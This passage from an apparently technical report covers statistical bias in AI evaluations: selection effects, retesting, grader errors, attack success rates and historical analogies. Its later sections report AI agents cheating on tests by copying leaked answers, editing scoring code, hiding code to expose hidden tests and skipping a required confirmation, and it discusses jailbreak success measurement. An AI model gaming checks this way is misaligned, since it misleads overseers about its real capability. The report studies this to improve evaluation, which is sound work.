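This is also the mean of θ given y, because the density is normal. The weight w is the share of the variance in observed rates that comes from real differences.

With ten runs and rates around 30%, the noise variance σ² is 0.3 × 0.7/10, or 0.021. If all the configurations are equally good, τ² and w are zero, and the estimate is 30% however many successes the best one recorded. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, τ² is 0.01 and w is 0.32, so an observed rate of 53% gives an estimate of 37%. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate is 45%.

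An evaluator can estimate τ² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed rates, but with ten configurations the estimate is very rough. Even if all ten are equally good, in about one test in seven the observed variance will be at least 1.5 times the noise variance, and the evaluator will infer a w of a third or more.

For counts of successes, the beta-binomial model gives a similar formula without assuming normal errors. Its prior, a beta distribution with parameters a and b, has the same influence on the estimate as a earlier successes and b earlier failures. After s successes in n runs, the estimate is

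(a + s)/(a + b + n),

which is the shrinkage formula with w = n/(n + a + b). The uniform prior described earlier has a = b = 1. For a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a is 6 and b is 14. The best configuration in the example, with its average of 5.3 successes, then gets an estimate of 11.3/30, or 38%. Two thirds of the excess is gone. The rest remains because this prior allows for real differences, and the example has none.

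If the prior is right, the estimate needs no further correction for selection, because it is the average true rate of all configurations with that score, including the winner. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian estimates of this type for the same reason and called them "disciplined skepticism".

### Testing the winner again

An evaluator can correct the estimate without a prior by running the chosen configuration again and reporting only the new runs. Pooling the old runs with the new ones would restore part of the upward bias. In the example, the pooled rate averages 41% with ten runs of each. Repeating the retest until it gives a high score would also bias the estimate upward.

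Ten new runs are too few for a useful estimate, so an evaluator with a limited budget should give the retest many more runs than any one configuration had in the search. If the evaluator tailored the prompt to particular tasks, the retest should also use new tasks.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments in which a decision-maker picks the option that scores best, and compared ways of correcting that score. Sample splitting uses half the data to choose the option and the other half to estimate its value. This removes the upward bias but makes a wrong choice more likely, because the choice is based on less data. Cross-fitting repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates. It was best at removing bias when the options were similar, while the uncorrected score worked best when one option was clearly better.

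Berman and colleagues also ran a simulation based on data from a platform that companies use to compare versions of a web page. Cross-fitting again removed bias best, shrinkage gave the smallest squared errors, and the uncorrected scores were best for choosing an option. An evaluator who can do new runs avoids this conflict by using all the old runs to choose an option and the new ones to estimate its performance.

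### Selection in self-improvement loops

Automated searches for better prompts involve a lot of selection. In a self-improvement loop, a model proposes changes to its own instructions or tools, and a program scores each change on a small set of questions and keeps it if the score rises. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran such loops with small Qwen models, which wrote four new versions of their instructions in each round. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection.

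With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 others. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang had registered their hypotheses before these runs.

The first rewrite of a simple one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the version they would have replaced, depending on the model and task. When most changes do harm, a higher score is often just luck. In one of Hu and Tang's calculations, each change lowers true accuracy by e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. If the program keeps only changes that raise the score, their measured effect is too high by 1.53e on average. The kept changes therefore appear to improve accuracy by about 0.5e, although each one reduces it by e.

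Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published tool that improves instructions automatically. With 16 selection questions, the score GEPA uses to choose between candidate instructions rose by 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, while real accuracy rose by 19.2. On questions from bank customers, the score rose by 18.8 points and accuracy by 1.2. On school mathematics, the score rose by 6.2 points and accuracy fell by 0.9. The results GEPA's developers published come from separate tests, not from these selection scores.

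Shrinkage and fresh data both reduced the overestimate. In one analysis of rounds with 16 questions, the best candidate's measured advantage over the others in its round was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinkage reduced this error to at most 0.6 points. A check on 64 new questions, which used a tenth of the search budget, removed the average bias in a loop's total gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain, so a check of this size often can't show whether a particular loop helped.

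Hu and Tang tested instructions for answering questions, using models with up to 27 billion parameters. They did not test agents. They expect the overstatement to be larger where outcomes vary from run to run, as in attack tests.

### Errors that fresh data repeat

Fresh data correct for luck because the new errors are unrelated to the ones that influenced the choice, but they don't correct an error that also occurs in the new data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show this for decisions based on a *misspecified* model, a statistical model whose form can't match reality.

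In the simplest example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose up to a peak, then drops to zero at the maximum dose. An analyst fits a straight line that starts at zero. If the peak is at 99% of the maximum dose, the line is accurate overall, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak benefit. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst picks the maximum dose and predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit, when the true benefit is zero. A second line fitted to new data makes the same prediction, so sample splitting doesn't reveal the error.

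Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in a realistic simulation of a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance, yet the usual method of evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%. They also reviewed 55 papers from one management journal that used data to improve decisions and reported the expected benefit. In 53 of them, the estimate was vulnerable to this error.

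Comparing a fixed set of options by their average measured outcomes doesn't have this problem, as Bastani and colleagues note, so a retest is still reliable if successes are counted correctly. But if an automatic grader wrongly accepts a certain type of answer, a search for the highest score will tend to find configurations that produce it. New runs with the same grader will repeat the false successes, so the evaluator has to check the winning runs in another way, for instance by reading them.

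### Attackers also search for the best configuration

A planner may object to all these corrections because attackers try prompts and tools until they find a combination that works, rather than using an average configuration. The best result therefore seems the right basis for a risk estimate, and shrinking it could hide a real danger.

The planner is right about real differences between configurations. If one prompt makes a model better at stealing files, an attacker who finds it can reuse it. The jump from 5% to 71% that Google's researchers achieved with new scaffolding for GPT-4 Turbo is far too large to be luck, and averaging it away would be wrong. But part of a best score usually comes from luck in the evaluator's runs, and an attacker who copies the configuration doesn't benefit from that luck.

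In the original example, all of the excess was luck. Suppose instead that true rates do vary between configurations, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the beta prior above. An evaluator again tests ten configurations ten times each. On average:

| Measure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest rate recorded | 58% |
| True rate of the configuration that recorded it | 39% |
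| True rate of the best of the ten configurations | 46% |

The recorded rate overestimates the chosen configuration's true rate by 19 points and the best configuration's true rate by 12. Berman and colleagues call the 7-point difference between the two true rates regret, the loss from picking the wrong configuration.

An attacker who knew which of the ten configurations was best would succeed 46% of the time, not 58%. An attacker who had to find it using ten runs of each would do no better than the evaluator, and would on average choose a configuration that succeeds 39% of the time. Attackers are subject to the optimizer's curse too, although those who can easily do more runs on their own computers can reduce it.

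A retest of the evaluator's choice can still understate the risk from a more thorough attacker. If someone could search a hundred configurations from the same distribution and identify the best, its true success rate would be about 57%. This is close to the 58% in the table only by coincidence, because the luck in a recorded score depends on how many runs the evaluator made, not on how widely attackers will search. To allow for such attackers, the evaluator should search more widely and retest several of the leading configurations, since the best one may not have scored highest the first time. The planner can add a stated margin for configurations nobody has tried.

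Even a lucky run matters if an attacker needs only one success. In that case, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, is a better measure than the highest recorded rate. A successful run may also produce something the attacker can reuse. If one run in a thousand writes working attack code, the attacker can copy the code and use it on every system with the same flaw. The evaluator then needs to estimate both the chance that at least one run produces working code and how often that code succeeds on other systems.

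## How early trials held up in medicine, policy and war

If selection inflates the best results, those results should shrink when someone repeats the experiments. Researchers in psychology and medicine have repeated enough promising experiments to measure the drop, and official reviewers have made similar comparisons for government programmes and weapons. Most early results did shrink, though by very different amounts and for several reasons besides selection.

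### Repeated experiments

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Its 270 researchers used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to review each plan. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the repeats.

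Of the 97 studies that had originally reported a positive finding, 35 produced a significant result in the same direction when repeated. The repeats had an average power of 92% to detect an effect of the original size, so about 89 should have succeeded if the original estimates had been accurate. Effects from a social psychology journal shrank to about a quarter of their original size, while those from a cognitive psychology journal remained more than half as large. Cognitive experiments more often test the same people under several conditions, which tends to give them more power and so reduces how much they overestimate effects.

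Selection is the most likely main cause. Nearly all the original studies had significant results, which would be very surprising if researchers and journals published whatever they found. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* recounts that the American Psychological Association and others suggested instead that hidden differences between the original studies and the repeats made the repeats fail. Such differences surely exist, but on their own they should make some effects larger and others smaller.

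Later projects found drops at least as large. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* cites another 28 repeated psychology studies, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* covers 26 experiments, and *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* compares laboratory results. The rows below use different scales, so only the last column can be compared across rows, and only roughly.

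| Repeated results | Original effect | Repeated effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 in psychology, 2015 (mean) | 0.403 | 0.197 | 49% |
| 28 in psychology, later (median) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 26 online experiments (mean) | 0.563 | 0.253 | 45% |
| 97 in cancer biology (median) | 2.96 | 0.43 | 15% |

In cancer biology, 94 of the 97 effects were smaller when the experiments were repeated. Hidden differences between the original experiments and the repeats could explain such a lopsided result only if the original teams had mostly worked under unusually favourable conditions.

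Individual results varied widely around these averages. Among the online experiments, effects kept about 70% of their original size in the 14 that produced a significant result again, and about 3% in the other 12. Sorting experiments by how the repeat turned out exaggerates this gap somewhat, since lucky repeats land in the first group. One effect grew to 136% of its original size. An evaluator who cut every original result to 45% would therefore have been badly wrong about most of them.

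### Medicine

Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, looked for very large effects among 85,002 comparisons of treatments in the Cochrane Database, a collection of reviews of medical trials. They called an effect very large if it was statistically significant and had an odds ratio of at least 5, meaning that the odds of recovery (the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering) were at least five times as high in one group of patients as in the other.

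In almost 10% of the comparisons, the first published trial found a very large effect. Ninety per cent of these effects shrank in analyses that included other trials, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. If 20% of untreated patients recover, an odds ratio of 11.88 means that 75% of treated patients recover, and a ratio of 4.20 means that 51% do. When a very large effect first appeared in a later trial, it shrank 98% of the time, and the median odds ratio fell from 10.02 to 2.60. The combined analyses include the trial that found the very large effect, so the other trials alone would probably show a steeper drop.

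The cause was again selection, made worse by small samples. Half of the first trials that found very large effects recorded 18 or fewer events, such as recoveries or deaths. Very large effects were unusually common for laboratory measurements and unusually rare for deaths. Pereira and colleagues examined 500 of these topics in detail and found that 46 kept a very large, strongly significant effect, none of them on mortality. Treatments evidently change blood tests much more easily than they save lives, so a test that measures a convenient substitute for the harm of interest may mislead.

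In drug development, phase 2 trials look for signs that a drug works, usually in a limited number of patients, and phase 3 trials test promising drugs on a larger scale. According to Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies that are ultimately approved* (2025), 32.5% of patients in phase 2 cancer trials were in a trial whose treatment advanced to phase 3. Because this is a share of patients, large trials affect it more than small ones. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* reports that roughly half of the drugs that enter late-stage development fail during or after the decisive trials, mostly over safety or effectiveness.

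In *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined why phase 3 trials can fail to confirm phase 2 results. Phase 3 did not confirm that the product worked in 14 cases, that it was safe in one, or either in seven. The FDA picked these cases because their results diverged, so they show causes of divergence but not its rate. One cause was ending a test too soon. In a passage quoted in RAPS's *22 case studies where phase 2 and 3 results diverge*, the FDA gives the example of bitopertin, a drug whose short-term results did not lead to a long-term benefit.

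### Early trials that understated the later effect

The same FDA report also shows the opposite error. In eight of the 22 cases, the early trial had made the product look safer than it was. One was semagacestat, an Eli Lilly drug whose toxicity did not show up in phase 2. Small trials often miss uncommon harms. A trial with 200 patients has a 67% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 500.

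Selection exaggerates the benefits found in drug trials, while small samples hide harms, and anyone applying lessons from medicine to AI has to keep these two errors separate. A model's successful attack is comparable to a benefit found in a trial. Ten or twenty runs without a successful attack are more like a small trial that missed a side effect, and they give an evaluator no reason to lower the risk estimate.

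The first trial of penicillin in patients understated its benefit. *Should We Treat Depression with drugs or psychological interventions?* recounts that manufacturers had made very little of the drug, and that many patients died while others improved until the supply ran out. Penicillin later halved the death rate, from 12% with the older sulfa drugs to 6%. The trial's conditions were harder than those of later use because a shortage unrelated to the drug itself limited the dose. A test that stops an AI agent after a small amount of computing time can understate the agent's capability in the same way.

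### Nudges in journals and in government

A *nudge* is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler form or a reminder letter, that leaves the options and prices unchanged. Early successes led hundreds of organisations worldwide to adopt nudges (*Scaling Nudges*, 2025). *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) then measured how well nudges worked at two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. The units had recorded every trial they ran, including the failures, and the study used 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people.

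The average nudge in academic journals raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or some 5 points, to selective publication combined with small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

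An earlier version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), shows how the selection worked. The median group that received a nudge had 484 people in the journal studies and 10,006 in the government trials. A typical journal study could reliably detect only effects above 6.3 points, so a nudge with a true effect of 1 or 2 points would usually appear in a journal only if chance had inflated the estimate. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that, of the studies without a significant result, researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten. Journal studies with large samples found effects of around 1 point, similar to those in the government trials.

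That version attributed the entire gap to publication bias, and the final one lowered the share to 70%. The change shows that even with 126 fully recorded trials, the share assigned to each cause depends on the statistical model. DellaVigna and Linos also ruled out governments' lack of expert help as a cause, because government trials with academics directly involved had an average effect of 1.0 points.

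DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the government result. The median forecast was 4 points, but the median among people who ran nudges for a living was 1.95, much closer to the actual 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos still regard 1.4 points as a likely lower bound on what nudges can do, because it averages over every version the units tried, and an organisation can go on to use the version that worked best.

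### Bombing by night

In January 1941 Britain's Air Staff planned a campaign against German synthetic oil plants and assumed that half of the bombers would find their target. Only a few months earlier, Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, had put the share at between one in three and one in five. Photographs available by then also showed no major damage to two plants at Gelsenkirchen, which crews had reported attacking with a total of 296 aircraft.

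That summer David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared crews' claims with 633 photographs from raids in June and July. Of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their target, only a third had come within five miles of it. The share was two thirds over French ports and one tenth over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It was two fifths under a full moon and one fifteenth with no moon. These figures exclude crews who had not claimed an attack. Including every aircraft sent out lowers each share by a third, to about 7% for the Ruhr.

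The main cause was poor scoring. A crew that navigated to the wrong place in the dark usually believed it was the right one, so the same mistake caused both the miss and the report of success. Distance, darkness and German defences made the error larger.

Senior officers objected to the Butt Report. One suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who later led Bomber Command, thought the best crews got them, in which case the true record was even worse. Nearly half of the photographs were also not taken at the moment of bombing. None of this could plausibly explain so large a gap between the crews' claims and the photographs, and the Air Staff accepted that navigation needed urgent improvement.

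Another plan failed in the same months because of how the Germans responded. The RAF flew escorted daylight raids around Calais, partly to draw German fighters there and leave Germany more exposed. But the Germans were willing to leave areas within British fighter range undefended, and they kept fighters near vital targets beyond that range. By the end of July, Peirse called the expectation that the raids would draw them away "over-optimistic".

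Accuracy could also be a poor measure of harm. Canada's official history of its wartime air force describes a later raid on Berlin in which 5 of 468 bombing photographs were within three miles of the aiming point. The raid still destroyed 13 industrial works and 2,115 houses. By then Bomber Command was attacking whole cities, and a bomb that missed its aiming point by miles could still hit another district. A planner who counted only accurate runs would have greatly underestimated the destruction.

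### Patriot missiles in the Gulf War

During the 1991 Gulf War, official assessments credited the Patriot system with destroying 100% of the Iraqi Scud missiles. In *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the House Committee on Governmental Operations traces how the figure later fell to 96%, 80%, 70% and then at most 52%. The Army was highly confident that Patriots had destroyed 25% of the warheads they targeted, but the committee found a strong case for only 9%.

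Much of the decline came from correcting the scoring. A Patriot explodes near the point where its computer predicts the target will be, and the computer records a "probable kill". It could do so even when the explosion was six times farther away than the distance that gave a good chance of destroying the warhead. The Scuds also broke up as they fell, and at least 45% of the 158 Patriots were fired at debris or false targets. The Army counted a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of a kill, although some units had not searched for damage and many Scuds had come down in the desert or the sea.

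The Army's method had no proper baseline either. Some Scuds that no Patriot engaged broke up and failed to explode, as supposedly intercepted ones did. The same problem arises when an evaluator credits a model with a success that its user would have had without it.

The Patriot missile's true success rate against Scuds remains unknown. The Army had not collected the data needed to establish it, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of cases and weaker evidence in another 16%, but the remaining 75% are not all proven misses. Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued from video recordings that almost all of roughly 25 attempts had missed by hundreds of metres. Peter Zimmerman objected that a Scud could travel 35 metres between video frames,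 so a hit could look like a late explosion. That error is real but seems too small to explain misses of several hundred metres.

*Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992) reports a separate failure, in which a software fault made one battery's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. After more than 100 hours of continuous operation, the battery looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky. An afternoon's test would hardly have revealed the fault.

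The House committee called for realistic tests, since scripted ones can miss problems that appeared in the Gulf. In a scripted interception, the crew knows roughly when and from where an intact target will arrive. A high score shows that the system can hit such a target, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle debris or how a battery would perform after four days on alert. A scripted target also doesn't change its behaviour after the first interception. Iraq may not have adapted on purpose, since the Scuds broke up because of their poor design, but a more capable opponent could release decoys.

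### What carries over to AI

The causes of these gaps carry over to AI much better than their sizes do. The planner in the earlier example has a 30% success rate from the copied network, 100 attacks a year, a 2% success rate without AI and a cost of $1 million per success. If the planner halves the test result, in line with the psychology repeats, the success rate is 15% and the added harm is $13 million a year. If the planner keeps about a sixth of it, as with nudges, the rate is just under 5% and the added harm is $2.8 million. The network test gives no reason to prefer either ratio. Both ratios also describe differences between treated and untreated groups, so they would suit a measurement of uplift better than a raw success rate.

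A discount makes sense only where the problem it corrects is present. If an evaluator fixes the prompt and tools in advance and reports every run, there is no selective publication to correct, and the nudge discount would make the estimate too low. If the only evidence of success comes from an automatic grader that the agent can satisfy by accident, the Patriot's "probable kill" is the better comparison, and the evaluator should inspect the runs before choosing any discount. Where possible, measuring the gap in the field concerned is better still, for instance with a randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory like the one the research group Active Site ran.

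Old discounts are especially unreliable for AI, partly because models improve between test and use. A drug is the same molecule in phase 3 as in phase 2, but a model may acquire better tools within months, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Project Naptime. If a test overstates success in the field by a factor of two and the field rate then doubles, the original figure becomes correct. Bomber Command is a closer parallel than medicine because it set out to improve its navigation as soon as it had read Butt's figures, which described only the summer of 1941.

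AI models also differ from bombers in how cheaply they can be copied. In September 1941 the British Air Staff calculated that its plan to destroy 43 German towns needed 4,000 heavy bombers, each with a trained crew. Adding attempts was therefore difficult, and a low success rate limited the damage. Someone who runs an AI model can add attempts for little more than the price of computing. If the true success rate is a sixth of the measured one but attackers make twelve times as many attempts as the planner assumed, there will be twice as many successes as predicted. Copying may also help defenders, because identical copies are likely to share weaknesses and a defence that stops one may stop them all.

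## Checking whether recorded successes and failures are real

David Bensusan-Butt could check the bomber crews' claims only because some aircraft carried cameras. Evaluators of AI agents have a much fuller record. The log, or transcript, of a run contains the agent's instructions, every command it issued, the computer's output, and often the model's written reasoning. A reader of the log can see how the agent reached its result, which a recorded pass or fail doesn't show.

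Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs from well-known agent tests and compared their findings with published reports by AISI, METR and other evaluators. They group the problems by which conclusion each one undermines. Threats to *internal validity* make a score a poor measure of capability under test conditions, and threats to *external validity* make that capability a poor guide to performance in real use. They also found agents that reached the correct final answer but took harmful steps along the way, such as a web agent that skipped a confirmation its rules required. Their collection isn't a random sample, so it shows which errors occur but not how common they are.

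Kirgis and colleagues' most detailed case is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and must follow an airline's written policy. They examined runs by 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the answer key required a cancellation that the policy forbade. When they dropped the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (the rate at which agents pass a task five times out of five) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the average on the faulty tasks was below 2%.

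This audit could hardly have lowered the score, because it started from tasks that almost every agent failed, and its automated judges were instructed to ignore any run not marked as a failure. It would have missed an answer key that accepted wrong actions. The corrected figure also depends on who checks the tasks. A team at Amazon had flagged 24 of the same 50 tasks, but only 20 of those were among the 25.

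A correct score can still mislead about real use. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when the simulated customer pressed for something against the rules.

### False successes

The simplest false successes come from leaked answers. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that found the test's own dataset on a public site and copied the answers. In a hacking test, agents found online write-ups of the puzzles that contained the secret strings they were supposed to extract. Other agents satisfied the grader with shortcuts, such as writing programs that returned the expected answer without computing it or changing the scoring code to report success.

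A model may also have seen the answer during training, even if nothing in the log looks wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions never mentioned. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later release of the same software.

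Lenient graders cause false successes even when the agent doesn't cheat. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer programming tasks. For 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found this problem in 4.1% of the tasks.

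Leaked answers were a problem on SWE-Bench Pro too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a vendor writing on its own blog, describes an audit in which Cursor, which makes programming tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

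If this second-hand account is right, about 55 points of the original score came from looked-up fixes, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer look them up. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Counting every looked-up fix as a failure would have put the score at 32%, which is far too low.

There is no standard discount for cheating because cheating rates vary so much between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on a tracker by the security company Gray Swan. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1% on that tracker, compared with 11% on CheatBench, so even a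 single model's rate doesn't carry over between tests.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that an agent has still succeeded even if it took an unforeseen route. They reply that a test exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, so the evaluator has to ask whether the agent would also succeed in a different environment. The objection has some force in attack tests, since an intruder who finds a password in a forgotten file has broken in, and real companies leave such files around too. But an agent that reads the answer from the grader's folder has used something that no real target contains. The evaluator should still record how the agent reached that folder, since breaking into a grader may itself take hacking skill.

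### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

For one recent model, the treatment of cheating changed the result by a factor of more than twenty. The measure was METR's *time horizon*, the length of task at which an agent has a given chance of success, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people first complete most of a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to establish how long each takes. The agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

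p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours or have an even chance of success on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight.

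In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
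|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

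Each way of handling runs where the model cheated assumes something about how it would have done without cheating. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which assumes the model would have failed every time. Cursor's figures suggest that this can be badly wrong. Counting cheating as success assumes the model would always have succeeded. Leaving the runs out assumes it would have done as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which overestimates its capability if models cheat most when a task is too hard for them. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, as Cursor did, would measure how the model does without cheating.

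METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

METR has since changed its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks raise the level of capability the tests can measure, but evaluators still have to decide how to count a run in which the agent cheated.

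### Grader errors when successes are rare

Even an accurate grader can produce mostly false successes if real ones are rare. Let α be the true success rate, d the share of real successes that the grader detects, and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The recorded rate r is then, on average,

r = dα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this formula to attacks on AI models.

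Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the grader detects 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures. In a thousand runs, it will on average accept 9 of the 10 real successes and about 20 of the 990 failures. The recorded rate is about 2.9%, and over two thirds of the recorded successes are false. The same grader does much better when success is common:

| True success rate | Recorded rate | Share of recorded successes that are false |
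|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 17% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 5% |

At 30% the recorded rate is slightly too low, because the grader misses more real successes than it adds false ones.

Retries increase the error caused by lenient grading. Suppose an agent attacks a target it can never breach, and the grader has an independent 2% chance of wrongly recording a success on each attempt. Over fifty attempts, the chance of at least one recorded success is about 64%. An evaluator using pass@50 would wrongly conclude that the agent can breach most such targets.

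Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

α = (r − f)/(d − f).

When successes are rare, the estimate of the true success rate depends heavily on f, the fraction of failed runs that the grader accepts. If an evaluator tests the grader on 100 failed runs and it accepts two, the 95% interval for f is about 0.2% to 7%. With a recorded success rate of 2.9%, the true rate could then be anything from zero to about 3%.

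Reading the recorded successes works much better. In the example, a person reads 29 logs and finds the 9 real successes. The 971 recorded failures include one more, and a reader who checks a hundred of them at random has only about a 10% chance of finding it. Missing one success in ten hardly matters, but if the grader detected only half of the real successes, someone reading the recorded successes would find five and have no sign of the other five. The evaluator should therefore also test the grader on runs in which someone has deliberately done the task correctly.

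### Comparing attack success rates

An *attack success rate* is the share of attacks on an AI model that a human or automated judge counts as having produced harmful behaviour. Developers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing two rates is fair only if they represent comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately.

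One published comparison of *jailbreaks*, methods for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, broke the first condition. It reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model fifty times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge of success. The models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to new ones.

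The second condition fails if the judge makes different errors on different models. In one example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it records a success rate of 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because it counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more successful attacks on the second. In a real case, judges frequently mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake on other models.

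The requests also have to be harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps. The set also had ten prompts on political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

Unusable output is another source of error. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents obey instructions an attacker has planted in their data. The share of usable output ranged from 38.7% to 100% depending on the model, and the success rate covered only that share. If 40% of a model's output is usable and 20% of that shows a successful attack, the overall rate could be anywhere from 8% to 68%, depending on how much of the unusable output hides a successful attack.

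Wang and colleagues also give a reason to distrust a single score for a judge. On a test that asks models to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, a judge that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 out of 1 on the main measure, which is higher than five of the 21 real models score. Evaluators should therefore report d and f separately for any judge.

### False failures

In guidelines published in 2024, METR distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. A *spurious failure* has little to do with the model's capability, and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. A *real failure*, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR also describes *trade-offs*, in which a fix for one task may cause problems on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other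 tasks.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators improve the agent on practice tasks and then run the test. They fix any remaining spurious failures, or count those runs as successes, and leave the real failures alone. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether the two kinds of failure behave as it expected.

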